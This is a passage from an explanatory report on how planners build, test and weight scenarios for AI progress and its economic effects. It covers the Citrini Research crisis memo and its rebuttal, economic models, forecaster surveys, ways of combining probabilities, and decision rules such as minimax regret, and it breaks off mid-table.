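If the length of task that AI can handle doubles faster each time, it becomes unlimited after five years, almost regardless of how capable the AI was at the start. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption of acceleration and little on the data about current systems. Eli Lifland, a co-author, acknowledged and corrected errors in the model. He defended the assumption by arguing that an AI with sufficiently general skills could handle a task of any length, so the curve has to steepen at some point. This argument is reasonable, but forecasters still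 have to use their own judgement about when the curve will steepen.

In early 2026 the authors graded the part of their story set in 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later revised the figure to 75 per cent, and then to a range of 70 to 90 per cent. In the story, Agent-4 appears 29 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace it would arrive around the end of 2028, at 75 per cent in mid-2028, and at 70 to 90 per cent between December 2027 and September 2028.

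These are good results for such a detailed forecast, though the forecasters graded their own work. The grades also cover a period before AI could do most AI research, so they do not yet test the very fast takeoff that Kapoor and Narayanan doubt.

### Citrini's crisis of 2028

An investment research firm used the same form to test portfolios. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is a memo dated 30 June 2028 that looks back on a financial crisis. The firm published it on 22 February 2026 and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". The memo assumes that the optimists are right about AI and explores how that could harm the economy:

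- In 2026, coding agents let companies build their own versions of software they used to rent. Software suppliers cut prices, and they lose more sales when clients lay off staff and cancel licences. The suppliers respond by cutting their own staff and buying more AI.
- In early 2027, AI agents shop on behalf of consumers and compare every price. Travel sites, insurers, estate agents and delivery apps lose the income they earned from customers' habits and impatience, and card companies lose fees.
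- By the second quarter of 2027, the United States is in recession. Laid-off office workers have taken worse-paid jobs, and frightened colleagues are saving more.
- Later in 2027, software companies default on loans from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. Life insurers hold much of this debt, regulators tighten their rules, and markets crash in November.
- By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 index of American shares is 38 per cent below its peak of October 2026. Lenders have begun to doubt the mortgages of people with excellent credit records.

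A loop drives the whole chain. AI improves, companies replace workers with it, the laid-off workers spend less, and companies with falling sales buy more AI to protect their margins. In an ordinary recession, falling demand eventually stops whatever caused the recession, such as overbuilding. Citrini Research argues that nothing would naturally stop this loop.

The memo's AI suppliers do very well, at least at first. Nvidia posts record revenue, and the cloud companies still spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres. This scenario belongs in the Boom cell of the region's grid, because capability grows fast and the data centres stay full. The region would get its loan repaid, but its income tax revenue would collapse, a danger that a treasurer who read only the cell's name would miss. In the memo, American federal receipts run 12 per cent below forecast in early 2028.

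Simple arithmetic can check several of the links. The memo attributes 75 per cent of discretionary spending to white-collar workers and estimates that a 2 per cent fall in their employment cuts total discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. If the people who lost their jobs had spent as much as the average white-collar worker and then stopped all discretionary spending, the fall would be 1.5 per cent. The rest could come from workers who kept their jobs but cut back by 2 to 3 per cent out of fear, or from layoffs falling on the highest earners. Both are possible, but the memo's figure depends on at least one of them.

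The card-fee link is weaker. In the memo, shopping agents avoid card fees of 2 to 3 per cent by paying in stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to the dollar. Chen (2026) notes in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* that these fees pay for about 1 per cent in cashback and 0.3 per cent in fraud protection, and that moving money in and out of stablecoins costs 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. If the card fee is 2.5 per cent, the shopper and merchant together would gain at most 0.7 per cent by switching to stablecoins, and could lose 0.3 per cent.

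The lending link is stronger. The Bank for International Settlements' *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026) puts private credit loans to online software firms at over $500 billion, or 19 per cent of direct loans. The memo's worst example is a loan to the software company Zendesk that falls to 58 cents on the dollar. If every software loan fell that far, lenders would lose about $210 billion, or 8 per cent of their direct loans. According to the memo, such losses should have been survivable, and its crisis depends on the insurers and the mortgages.

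### Flight's rebuttal

Flight (2026), in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, replied two days later for the trading firm Citadel Securities. He began with the labour market, noting that advertised jobs for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year and that the share of American adults who used AI for work every day was fairly stable. Job adverts are a good early sign because, as Chen argues, firms will probably stop hiring before they lay people off. But these figures were for early 2026, when the chain of events in the memo had barely started. They showed that no spiral was under way, which Citrini Research had also said.

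Flight's second point was that new technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining uses become less profitable. Even if AI can improve itself, companies will not automatically adopt it at the same pace. The economist Anil Kashyap, quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, also thought that the memo had large organisations reacting "way, way more quickly than is plausible". Citrini Research's answer is that companies whose shares have halved cannot wait. This might hold for software suppliers, but it is less convincing for a hospital or an insurance company.

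The rebuttal also identified a constraint that the memo leaves out. Replacing office workers on a large scale would require far more computing power, and that demand would raise its price until some people were cheaper than machines. In the memo, AI that costs $200 a month does the work of a product manager who earned $180,000 a year, so the price would have to rise 75-fold before the manager became competitive. The constraint is weak on these numbers, but $200 is the price of a subscription, and a full-time job might use much more computing than a subscription covers. By April, Flight (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, thought markets were beginning to recognise this constraint.

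Flight's most technical objection came from national accounting. Every sale is also somebody's purchase, so he argued that productivity and measured output cannot surge while total demand collapses. This is a fair criticism of "Ghost GDP", the memo's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. It does not rule out the memo's later recession, because output falls along with demand there and the accounts still balance.

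Whether demand would fall depends on who receives the lost wages and how much of the money they spend. In the memo's example, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million, half of which goes to AI suppliers and half to the company's owners. Suppose workers spend 85 per cent of their income and owners 35 per cent, two figures that Chen discusses. If the AI suppliers put all their extra revenue into new data centres, total spending falls by about $5 million. If they spend only 35 per cent of it, total spending falls by $15 million.

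The suppliers in the memo are still investing heavily, which favours Flight, but money spent on Taiwanese chips does little for American demand. He added that lower prices would make people's incomes go further. Chen accepts this but points out that mortgage payments stay the same when prices fall.

Flight also expected democratic governments to tax and redistribute before wages collapsed. Citrini Research thought they would act too slowly, and its memo ends with Congress still arguing over transfers to displaced workers. Neither side offered much evidence on how quickly governments would act.

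Finally, he argued that new technology usually changes people's jobs without abolishing work. Office software turned out to help office workers, and John Maynard Keynes wrongly predicted in 1930 that his grandchildren would work 15 hours a week, because he underestimated how much more people would want to buy. The memo already contains a reply to this argument, which is that earlier technologies created jobs only people could do, whereas AI may be able to do the new jobs too. This disagreement depends on how capable AI will become, the same question that divides the laboratory leaders from their critics.

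Flight concluded that a lasting slump needs five things: faster AI adoption, almost complete replacement of labour, no fiscal response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power. If each had an even chance given those listed before it, all five would occur together about 3 per cent of the time. But his conditions are too strict, because a severe recession would not require AI to replace nearly everyone.

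### How published scenarios affect events

On Monday 23 February, the day after the memo appeared, the S&P 500 fell by about 1 per cent. DoorDash and American Express, both named in the memo, lost more than 6.5 per cent, and a fund of software shares lost 4.8 per cent (Nazareth, *Stocks hit by AI-disruption fears as IBM tumbles*). Burry shared the memo with the comment "And you think I'm bearish" (Stocktwits, *Michael Burry Cites This Interesting Thought Experiment From Citrini Research On AI*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the fall might be the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction.

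The memo was only partly responsible, because investors had other worries that day. The White House had just announced a 15 per cent tariff on imports. IBM fell 13 per cent after Anthropic announced that its Claude Code tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language used mainly on IBM's computers. Investment managers' shares were already under pressure because the lender Blue Owl was restricting withdrawals, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. The best evidence for the memo's influence is that shares also fell in companies it had singled out, such as DoorDash, that had little to do with COBOL or private credit.

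American Express shares fell by 7.2 per cent. If the memo caused the whole fall, and its scenario would halve the company's value, investors behaved as though the scenario had become 14 percentage points more likely overnight. The memo contained almost no new facts. The share price alone doesn't show whether investors noticed a risk they had overlooked or were misled by a vivid story, as the forecasters in Istanbul were.

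A published scenario can also make its own events more likely. In Citrini's scenario, boards cut staff and buy AI because their share prices have collapsed. A memo that lowers those prices adds to the pressure on boards, although one day's fall of 7 per cent is far from the 40 to 60 per cent in the story. Publication can also make the events less likely, because lenders who read the memo might stop financing software buyouts and a government might prepare support for displaced workers. If the crisis then did not happen, it would be hard to tell whether the memo had been wrong or had helped to prevent it.

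Vice-President J. D. Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Its story about a race with China could persuade an official to slow down or to race harder. A planner in a finance ministry faces a similar problem on a smaller scale, because a leaked scenario in which a named lender fails could start a run on that lender.

### Testing a story with economic models

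To build a formal model, a writer has to state how wages, investment and output affect one another. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into tasks of differing complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity and only people can do the rest, but that level rises over time. Korinek and Suh define AGI as AI that can do every task people can.

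Wages in this model depend on a race between automation and investment. Automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. Investment provides more machines for the automated tasks, which makes the remaining human work scarcer and more valuable. In a simplified version, φ is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the amount of capital, and L is the number of workers:

Output = 1 / (φ²/K + (1 − φ)²/L)

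Wage = (1 − φ)² × (Output/L)²

The squares reflect an assumption that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. With one worker, the results are:

| | Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Automation runs ahead of investment | 70% | 4 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Investment catches up | 70% | 8 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Full automation | 100% | 8 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

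In the last row, a worker and a unit of capital do the same job, so output is K + L and the wage stays at 1 no matter how much capital there is.

Korinek and Suh's main result is that the long-run path of wages depends on the most complex human tasks. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, people never run out of work and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, wages collapse when machines reach it, or possibly sooner. In Korinek's summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), full automation takes 20 years in the baseline AGI scenario and 5 years in the aggressive one.

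The model supports the first half of Citrini's story, in which output rises while wages fall. But it also suggests that the heavy investment in the memo would support wages until machines could do nearly everything, which is in tension with the fall in wages. The model can't test the memo's recession, because it assumes that everything the economy makes is sold and so leaves out the mechanism that would cause one.

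In the same year, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far lower estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving. About 20 per cent of tasks were exposed to AI, and companies could profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of 14.4 per cent, productivity would rise by 0.66 per cent over the decade.

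The inputs were reasonable in early 2024, but they came from studies of much weaker systems. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel soon put other published estimates into the same formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times the original result. METR's trial later found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, but newer models can complete far longer tasks than any in the early studies. Even if companies automated 80 per cent of the exposed tasks and saved 30 per cent on each, productivity would rise by only 4.8 per cent in a decade. The main difference between this model and Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios is that the scenarios assume AI can do nearly all tasks, including research.

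Chen, an engineer at New York University, has built a model of the demand spiral that includes new jobs for displaced workers, slow adoption and the large share of spending by high earners. He ran it 2,000 times with different inputs. In the median run, new jobs absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14 per cent of runs demand fell short by more than 30 per cent. That proportion depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

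Chen's formulas need checking too. He gives a threshold for AI's annual growth in capability above which the spiral becomes explosive. Without any new jobs, it is:

Threshold = (1 − βc)/(βc) × f′

Here β is how strongly firms react to falling sales, c is the share of wages that workers spend, and f′ is how readily AI replaces labour. His values of 0.30, 0.85 and 0.15 give a threshold of about 44 per cent a year, and new jobs would raise it further. He describes growth of 40 per cent as explosive, yet by the published formula none of his three growth scenarios exceeds the threshold. His wage data are of little help, because wage growth in AI-exposed occupations was already slowing before 2019, and the further slowdown up to 2023 was not statistically significant.

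Official forecasters have modelled less extreme events. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.3 per cent that year. It estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would cut that growth by 0.4 percentage points, or nearly half a trillion dollars of output. Faster gains from AI could raise growth by as much as 0.3 points in 2026 and by between 0.1 and 0.8 points a year in the medium term.

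The Fund's correction begins with investors losing faith in AI, so it belongs with Bust or Glut, whereas Citrini's crisis begins with AI working better than expected. The Fund's correction is also too mild to test the region's loan. Losing 0.4 points of world growth would probably not stop the developer from repaying, so the region would have to add a local shock, such as the tenant's bankruptcy.

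## Deciding whether to give the scenarios probabilities

Once the regional government has written a narrative for each cell of its grid, its treasurer will want to know how likely each one is. Planners disagree about whether to answer. The school of scenario planning that grew out of Shell normally leaves probabilities out, and the British and OECD AI scenarios omit them too. Some forecasters and at least one large fund manager publish them.

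### Arguments against and for

One objection to probabilities is that they can lead people to treat a set of scenarios as a single forecast. If a planner writes "45 per cent" beside Boom and "10 per cent" beside Glut, busy managers may prepare for Boom and ignore the rest. People who work through many scenarios also tend to give each one too high a probability, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found.

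A deeper objection is that nobody knows enough to assign the probabilities. The Government Office for Science, which put likelihoods outside the scope of its 2026 scenarios, argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty the way it can resolve risk. Hobbs and colleagues also withheld probabilities, because the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict AI progress up to 2030.

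The main reply is that readers will supply probabilities anyway, and often bad ones. Someone who treats the five British scenarios as equally likely gives slow AI progress a 40 per cent chance, continued progress 40 per cent and take-off 20 per cent. Doing the same with the four OECD scenarios gives a 50 per cent chance that progress stalls or slows. Neither organisation proposed these figures, which depend only on how many scenarios cover each kind of progress.

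Planners also need to weight the scenarios to divide a budget. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert predicted that Americans will report losing $46 billion to cybercrime in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Suppose these were the only two possibilities. Someone who gave rapid progress a 60 per cent chance would expect losses of $60.4 billion, and someone who gave it 5 per cent would expect $47.2 billion. A fraud agency that has to set one budget must choose a weight, even if only implicitly.

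Planners can meet the first objection by requiring a response to every scenario in the set, however unlikely. The second objection also applies to scenarios without numbers, because calling a scenario plausible implies that its probability is not negligible, and leaving one out implies that it matters less than those included. Stating a probability at least lets other people dispute these judgments.

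### The climate panel's emissions scenarios

Climate scientists have argued for 25 years about whether to give scenarios probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and deliberately gave none of them a probability. In 2001 it used them to project that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100.

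Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in the journal Nature that policymakers could not judge the danger from such a wide range without knowing how likely the upper end was. He argued that if the experts did not estimate the probabilities, people who knew less would have to guess them.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, refused in the same journal to give them probabilities. They argued that natural scientists can derive probabilities from repeated measurements, but that future emissions depend on population, technology and politics, which influence one another and unfold only once. They feared that probabilities from experts would hide the uncertainty by suggesting a consensus that did not exist.

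The two sides were partly talking about different things. Schneider wanted subjective probabilities, which express how strongly an informed person believes something and don't require repeated trials. But emissions also depend on what the readers of the scenarios decide to do, and subjective probabilities don't remove that difficulty. A government can't sensibly treat its own future policy as a matter of chance. This matters much less to a region deciding on one loan, which will hardly affect the pace of AI progress, than to the American government or Anthropic.

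The panel had not given its scenarios probabilities, but later in 2001 the scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated them as equally likely and calculated a 90 per cent chance that warming would fall between 1.7 and 4.9°C.

A second dispute was about RCP8.5, the highest of a later set of emissions pathways. It assumed high population growth, slow gains in energy efficiency and a nearly tenfold increase in coal use. According to Scientist Rebellion's *Solar, wind, and EVs have knocked out a doomsday climate scenario*, a 2010 paper placed RCP8.5 at the 90th percentile of plausible emissions and warned that the pathways were not forecasts. Thousands of studies then used RCP8.5, and many called it "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in Nature that this label was misleading. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway that same year because its total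 emissions since 2005 were within about 1 per cent of actual emissions.

The argument resumed in April 2026, when the Dutch climate researcher Detlef van Vuuren and his colleagues published a paper judging the pathway less probable than before. Roger Pielke Jr. of the American Enterprise Institute complained that scientists had always presented it as "where we were headed absent explicit climate policy", quoted in Manila Bulletin's *The worst climate future is less likely* (2026). Van Vuuren said it had always been a "low-probability, high-risk scenario", according to the German broadcaster DW. The French climate scientist Christophe Cassou credited climate policy with steering the world away from it.

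Pielke and Cassou could both be partly right. It is hard to tell how much of the change came from policy and how much from a poor starting assumption, because scientists never agreed on a probability that people could compare with what happened. This supports Schneider. But the 90th percentile was a kind of probability, and researchers still treated the pathway as the expected future. A planner who gives a scenario a low probability should therefore print the figure next to the scenario's name wherever it appears.

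Some researchers now put likelihoods beside the scenarios. *Probable Climates* (Behrndt, Thurston and colleagues, 2026) sets "likely" ranges and "probable" outcomes next to nine scenarios from the climate panel, the International Energy Agency and Shell.

### Why published AI scenarios don't add up to 100 per cent

Probabilities add up to 100 per cent only if exactly one of the outcomes will happen. The British scenarios don't meet this condition. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of each and thinks the world could move from one scenario into another.

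Suppose an official asks colleagues how likely the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios are. If they think she is asking whether much of each story will come true, they could reasonably answer 60 per cent for the first and 50 per cent for the second. These answers can total more than 100 per cent because both scenarios describe equally capable AI that many firms use. But if all six scores must match exactly, the probabilities of all five scenarios might add up to almost nothing, because they cover only 5 of the 15,625 possible combinations.

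The OECD scenarios have gaps between them. In one, AI can complete two-day software tasks in 2030, and in the next it can complete 24-day tasks. A future in which AI can complete ten-day tasks fits neither, so a planner would have to choose a boundary between the two.

The remedy is to define outcomes that cannot overlap and that cover every possibility, and only then to ask for probabilities. The region's own grid needs this fix because its definitions of fast and slow capability growth overlap. Both would be met if AI did 70 per cent of a remote office worker's tasks and skilled people did the open-ended remainder. The region can solve this by keeping its definition of fast growth and calling everything else slow. It should also name someone to judge the result in 2030, because people will argue about what counts as most of the tasks. On the returns axis, it only needs to count any return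 below 10 per cent a year as poor.

The region can then give each cell a probability. If fast growth has a 30 per cent chance, and good returns have a 50 per cent chance given fast growth, Boom and Glut get 15 per cent each. The figure for Glut covers every route to that outcome, not only the story in which the tenant moves to a newer site.

### Forecasts of slow, moderate and rapid progress

The most detailed probabilities for AI scenarios come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

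Its three scenarios describe what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same three in a separate survey and summarise them as follows:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
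- In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days and write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI performs it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Real progress will probably be uneven, so respondents judged which scenario would match it best overall. This rule also covers outcomes beyond the slowest and fastest scenarios, so progress even slower than the slow scenario still counts as slow.

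The Forecasting Research Institute first announced that the average expert in its LEAP survey saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, pointed out that the survey had actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who thought there was a 23 per cent chance that everyone would choose it, yet the first expert would see almost no chance of "rapid" being the most common choice. The institute revised both its report and its announcement, as a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges.

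The panel's most recent published weights for all three scenarios date from February and March 2026:

| Median forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 experts | 24% | 50% | 20% |
| 55 superforecasters | 26% | 54% | 15% |
| 706 members of the public | 28% | 49% | 20% |

The rows add up to less than 100 per cent because each figure is a separate median. Averages avoid this problem. In Karger and colleagues' survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, economists on average gave slow progress 38.6 per cent, moderate progress 47.4 per cent and rapid progress 14 per cent. The organisers checked that each person's three probabilities added up to 100 per cent and, if they didn't, invited that person to correct them.

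The median economist gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance in LEAP but 10 per cent in the other survey. LEAP surveyed different economists at a later date, and the wording may also have affected the answers, so a planner should not read much into the 10-point gap.

Both sets of weights may already be too cautious. In spring 2026 LEAP's median expert predicted that AI would be able to complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. On 8 May METR reported a model that could already manage 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). However, the rapid scenario also requires great advances in robotics, which this measure doesn't cover.

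The same spring survey used another set of mutually exclusive outcomes, a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. For 2040, experts on average gave AI a 35 per cent chance of ranking with electricity, 24 per cent with agriculture and 11 per cent with the rise of humans, which leaves 30 per cent for anything less important. Because the institute had asked the same question nine months earlier, it could measure how opinion had changed. The average forecast rose by 0.2 points on the ten-point scale among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters.

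Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they differed over what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they differed over how soon such AI would arrive. The region therefore has to put as much effort into estimating the chance of good returns given fast growth as into estimating the chance of fast growth.

### Vanguard's weights

Vanguard, the American fund manager, publishes probabilities for the economy. Vanguard's *AI and demographics*, a sponsored article for financial advisers, gives three outcomes:

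| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI sets off a surge in economic growth | 45–55% |
| AI disappoints, while ageing and government debt hold growth back | 30–40% |
| The future resembles the recent past, as most economists expect | 10–20% |

The figures come from a model that combines the business-cycle variables behind most economic forecasts with "megatrends", slower changes such as new technology and ageing. The midpoints of the three ranges add up to 100 per cent, so Vanguard evidently assumes that the outcomes do not overlap and cover every possibility. The list has no obvious place for a future like Citrini's, in which AI works very well and causes a depression.

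Vanguard is much more optimistic about growth than most economists. In its December 2025 outlook, it suggested that the American economy could eventually grow by 3 per cent a year. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected annual growth of 2.5 per cent in the years to 2030, or 3.3 per cent if AI progress was rapid. If Vanguard's surge means growth of about 3 per cent, Vanguard gives roughly even odds to growth that those economists would expect mainly with rapid AI progress, the scenario they thought least likely.

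Vanguard is less optimistic about shares, and its 2025 outlook is subtitled "Economic upside, stock market downside". InvestmentNews' *Vanguard warns AI boom may boost the economy* reports that its base case for American shares is a return of 5 to 7 per cent a year over the next decade. Returns of 8 to 10 per cent would require AI to be more transformative than expected, which Vanguard gives a relatively low probability. The region would therefore be wrong to copy the 45 to 55 per cent into its Boom cell, which requires good returns as well as fast progress in AI.

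### Combining two camps' probabilities

Suppose the region's advisers form two camps. One gives fast capability growth a 60 per cent chance, and the other gives it 5 per cent. The simplest way to combine them is the plain average:

(0.60 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.325, or 32.5 per cent

Another way is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the camps' odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 and 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. Averaging their logarithms is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

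√(1.5 × 0.053) = 0.28

0.28 / (1 + 0.28) = 0.22, or 22 per cent

The second result is lower because the sceptical camp is more confident. Its odds are 19 to 1 against fast growth, while the other camp's are only 3 to 2 in favour. Averaging in log-odds can give confidence too much influence. If the sceptics lowered their figure from 5 to 0.1 per cent, the plain average would fall only to 30 per cent, but the log-odds average would fall to 4 per cent. If they said zero, the log-odds average would be zero whatever the other camp thought.

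The plain average suits a planner who thinks that one camp understands AI and the other doesn't, but who can't tell which. Averaging in log-odds handles new evidence more consistently, because the result is the same whether the planner combines the camps' estimates before or after updating on the evidence. For example, a research result that both camps consider three times as likely if growth is going to be fast would move them to 82 and 14 per cent. The log-odds average would become 46 per cent in either order. The plain average would become 48 per cent if the camps update first, but 59 per cent if the planner combines their estimates first and then updates the average.

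Nobody in either camp believes 32.5 or 22 per cent, and a combined figure can hide more than it reveals. The two investors described earlier, who both put the chance of good returns at 44 per cent, show how:

| | Investor who expects fast growth | Investor who expects slow growth | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 32% | 16% | 24% |
| Glut | 48% | 4% | 26% |
| Steady Trade | 12% | 28% | 20% |
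| Bust | 8% | 52% | 30% |

The last column makes it look as though neither investor knows which cell is most likely, although each considers one cell much more likely than the others. The planner should average the investors' probabilities for each cell. If she instead averages their chances of fast growth, and separately their chances of good returns given fast or slow growth, the combined result is a 54 per cent chance of good returns, even though both investors put it at 44 per cent.

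Ranges of outcomes raise the same problem. Karger and colleagues asked economists for low, middle and high estimates of growth if AI progress is rapid. The median low and high estimates were 1.2 and 5.5 per cent a year up to 2030. When the researchers fitted a distribution to each economist's answers and averaged the distributions, the range widened to 1.2 to 6.4 per cent, because this method keeps the disagreement between economists. They prefer the medians for their main results because they expect them to be more accurate, and use the averaged distributions to study disagreement.

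A fraud agency could report the two camps' views in three ways, using the earlier figures for cybercrime:

- One combined number gives expected losses of $53.8 billion with the plain average or $51.3 billion with log-odds. This is enough to set a budget, but the reader can't see that anyone disagreed.
- Both numbers, 60 and 5 per cent, give $60.4 billion and $47.2 billion. The reader can ask each camp for its reasons, but somebody still has to set the budget.
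- A range from 5 to 60 per cent lets the agency test whether its plan works at every point in between. It also drops the link between each number and the argument behind it, and the true probability may lie outside it.

Reporting both numbers, with the reasons, is the best default. A planner who must have a single figure can add one, but she should state how she calculated it and how firm it is. The forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, reported how firm their figures were in *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts*. They wrote four scenarios for 2030 and held a workshop to forecast questions about them. Only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warned that the median forecasts had low to moderate resilience, meaning that they could easily change.

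### When to give one camp more weight

A group's better track record on the same subject can justify giving its forecasts more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the results that AI went on to achieve on four benchmarks, while superforecasters gave 9.7 per cent. If a planner started with equal weights and treated this as a single piece of evidence, she would give the experts 24.6/(24.6 + 9.7), or about 72 per cent, of the weight. If the 60 per cent camp in the example had earned that weight, the average would rise from 32.5 to about 45 per cent.

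She could go badly wrong by treating the four benchmark results as independent, because the same rapid progress in AI produced all of them. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together makes the experts look 65 times better, which would give them 98 per cent of the weight. The case for unequal weights also applies only to AI progress, because the experts had no such lead across the tournament as a whole.

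Independence matters within each camp too. If nine laboratory leaders say 60 per cent and one economist says 5 per cent, the average is 54.5 per cent. But if the nine all rely on the same scaling laws, together they provide little more evidence than one of them would. The planner should then average the two camps instead of the ten people, which brings the figure back to 32.5 per cent.

When advisers agree for unrelated reasons, the planner should be more confident than the average of their forecasts. Suppose two advisers start from even odds. One studies chip supply and the other studies research methods, and each concludes that fast growth has a 70 per cent chance. Any average of their forecasts is 70 per cent. But if their evidence is independent, the planner should multiply their odds of 7 to 3 together, which gives 49 to 9, or a probability of 84 per cent.

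## Choosing what to prepare for

Planners need to settle a disagreement about AI only if the answer would change what they do. Some preparations are worth paying for even if the sceptics are right about the odds, and others aren't worth it even if the enthusiasts are right, so it makes sense to test each preparation against both sides' probabilities before arguing further about which side is right.

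### Testing whether the disagreement matters

Suppose a hospital group can spend 2 on defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks. If AI capability grows fast, the attacks will come and the defences will avert a loss of 20. If growth is slow, the defences will achieve nothing. On average the spending pays if the chance of fast growth is above this threshold:

Threshold = cost of preparing / loss averted = 2/20 = 10 per cent

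In the earlier example, one camp gave fast growth a 60 per cent chance and the other gave it 5 per cent. The first camp expects a net gain of 10 from the defences and the second expects a net loss of 1, so they disagree about whether to buy them. If the defences averted a loss of 50, the threshold for buying them would fall to 4 per cent. The camps would then expect net gains of 28 and 0.5, and the group could buy the defences without deciding which camp understands AI better.

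The threshold also depends on how well the preparation works and what other benefits it has. If the defences prevented only half of the loss of 50, the threshold would rise to 8 per cent and the camps would disagree again. But if they also stopped ordinary attacks, saving the group 1.5 however fast AI improved, the net cost would fall to 0.5, and even with a loss of 20 the threshold would be only 2.5 per cent. Redesigning a preparation to add such benefits is often easier than getting the camps to agree about AI.

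The calculation treats a loss of 20 as ten times as bad as a loss of 2. If a loss of 20 would force the group to close its hospitals, the group should buy the defences even at a probability below the calculated threshold.

### A fund's choice between three portfolios

Choosing among several actions requires more than one threshold. A pension fund might have to decide whether to concentrate its money in AI companies, diversify or invest defensively. The table gives invented five-year percentage returns for each cell of the region's grid. These are returns on the fund's shares, not on the data centres.

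| Portfolio | Boom (fast growth, good returns) | Glut (fast, poor) | Steady Trade (slow, good) | Bust (slow, poor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated in AI | 90 | −30 | 30 | −50 |
| Diversified | 45 | −5 | 25 | −20 |
| Defensive | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Regret is the gap between what a portfolio earns in a cell and what the best available portfolio would have earned there. The best results in the four cells are 90, 5, 30 and 0, which give these regrets:

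| Portfolio | Boom | Glut | Steady Trade | Bust | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated in AI | 0 | 35 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Diversified | 45 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 45 |
| Defensive | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the fund chooses the diversified portfolio because its largest regret is smaller than that of any other portfolio. Under the max-min rule, the fund chooses the defensive portfolio, which has the best worst case because it never loses money.

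*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, describes max-min decisions as often too conservative. The fund's defensive portfolio shows why, since it saves 20 points in Bust compared with the diversified one but gives up 35 in Boom and 15 in Steady Trade. The review also describes how the economist Iverson applied minimax regret to climate policy in 2012. He treated three things as deeply uncertain: how much weight to give the environment against growth, how strongly the climate responds to emissions, and how much damage warming does.

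Neither rule uses probabilities. If the fund's advisers are willing to estimate them, the fund can calculate expected returns instead. Suppose the optimists give the four cells, in the order of the table, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, while the sceptics give them 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50.

| Portfolio | Expected return, optimists | Expected return, sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated in AI | 38 | −16 |
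| Diversified | 23.75 | −1 |
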